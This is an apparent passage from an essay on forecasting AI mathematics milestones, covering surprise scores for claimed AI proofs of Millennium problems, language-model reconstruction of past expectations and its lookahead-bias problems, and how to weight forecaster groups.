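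The claim counts toward the AI researchers' forecast if the mathematics is right, because they estimated when AI would be able to solve such a problem. AI may even have reached their milestone earlier, since their question mentions a Millennium problem only as an example. An OpenAI model disproved a geometric conjecture open since 1946 in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The milestone has not been reached under the Metaculus wording, because no journal has published the proof. The Manifold questions also can't resolve until the proof is accepted.

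If a line in the resolution criteria excludes the claim, September 2026 was another month without a solution. A group that had given a 4% chance of a solution by then had given a 96% chance of none, so the surprise is −log₂(0.96), or 0.06 bits. If the criteria include the claim, the same announcement carries 4.6 bits of surprise.

A second claim makes the LEAP result more secure. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians checked all the steps with several programs. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, so the proof would meet LEAP's requirement, which accepts substantial assistance from AI, but not Metaculus's,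 which requires the AI to work independently. If OpenAI's proof failed and Alpöge's held up, LEAP's milestone would have been reached ten weeks later, and its position in the constant-chance distribution would move only from 7% to 8%.

By November, people had also had time to revise their forecasts. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If the Riemann proof stands, their surprise is 3.3 bits. This figure can't be compared directly with those for September, because it covers a different event and a much shorter period.

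### Recovering beliefs from text

Surveys about AI milestones go back only a few years and seldom repeat the same question. Newspapers and books go back much further, so economists have tried using language models to work out from them what readers would have expected. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), Leland Bybee gave a model Wall Street Journal articles from 1984 to 2021 and asked it what each implied for variables such as share prices and economic growth. He then combined the answers for each period into a time series.

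Bybee tested the series against real surveys, including the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The series matched them closely and had some of the same errors, such as adjusting too slowly to news. The shared errors are more convincing than the close match, because a model that draws on knowledge of later events should be more accurate than the people it imitates. A reconstruction that predicts outcomes unusually well is therefore suspect.

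Most language models have read text from long after the date in question, so later information can easily get into their answers. Bybee checked for this with articles published after his model's training data ended, and the match with surveys persisted. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, however, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had a model predict companies' risks from conference calls held before the pandemic, and some of its predictions mentioned COVID-19. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models told to ignore later events still used what they had memorised. Removing names and dates was not enough either, because the models could often work out what the text was about.

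A stricter method is to train a model only on text written before the cut-off. He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) built a series of such models for successive years in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Training on less text usually makes a model less capable, and later information can still leak in. A web page with an old date may have been edited since, and a scanned book may have a modern introduction. People who write example answers to train the model to answer questions also write them with today's knowledge.

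To test this method on AI milestones, a researcher could train a model on text up to November 2024 and give it the questions from that December's AI Impacts survey. The researcher would have to remove articles about earlier survey rounds from the training data, since the model could otherwise repeat published results. A good imitation of the respondents should put the mathematics milestone near 2054. A date close to 2026 would suggest that later text had leaked into the training data, or that people who write about AI expect faster progress than those who answer surveys. One question isn't enough to tell, but the 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, and a second model with an earlier cut-off could answer questions about all of them. A good imitation should also repeat the respondents' inconsistencies, such as putting HLMI twice as far away when asked about specific years.

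Even without leaks, text represents only the people who write and publish. A model trained on mathematics journals would reflect the views of a different group than one trained on technology blogs. Until someone has tested the method on AI forecasts, its output is best kept separate from dated human answers and used mainly as a guide to where such answers might be found.

### When to combine sources with weights

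A researcher who needs one forecast for planning may want to give more weight to the group with the better record. This is reasonable when the groups answered the same question and have many comparable past forecasts to score, as in quarterly inflation surveys. Forecasts of AI milestones rarely meet either condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

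Suppose milestones of a certain kind have a 30% chance of arriving by their deadline, and one group always forecasts 30% while another always forecasts 20%. After five independent milestones, a researcher who picks the group with the better logarithmic score has a 53% chance of picking the wrong one, because the second group scores better if none or one of the milestones arrived. The first group's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 independent milestones. AI milestones tend to arrive together, so 300 of them would contain less information than 300 independent ones.

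With so few outcomes, equal weights are easier to defend than estimated ones, and the researcher should show how much the choice matters. If AI researchers gave a solution by September 2026 a 4% chance and LEAP experts gave it 7%, equal weights produce 5.5%. Giving AI researchers four times the weight of LEAP experts produces 4.6%, and the reverse produces 6.4%. Changing the assumed curve lowers LEAP's figure from 7% to 2%, so in this case knowing what the LEAP panel expected for the next year or two would help more than better weights.
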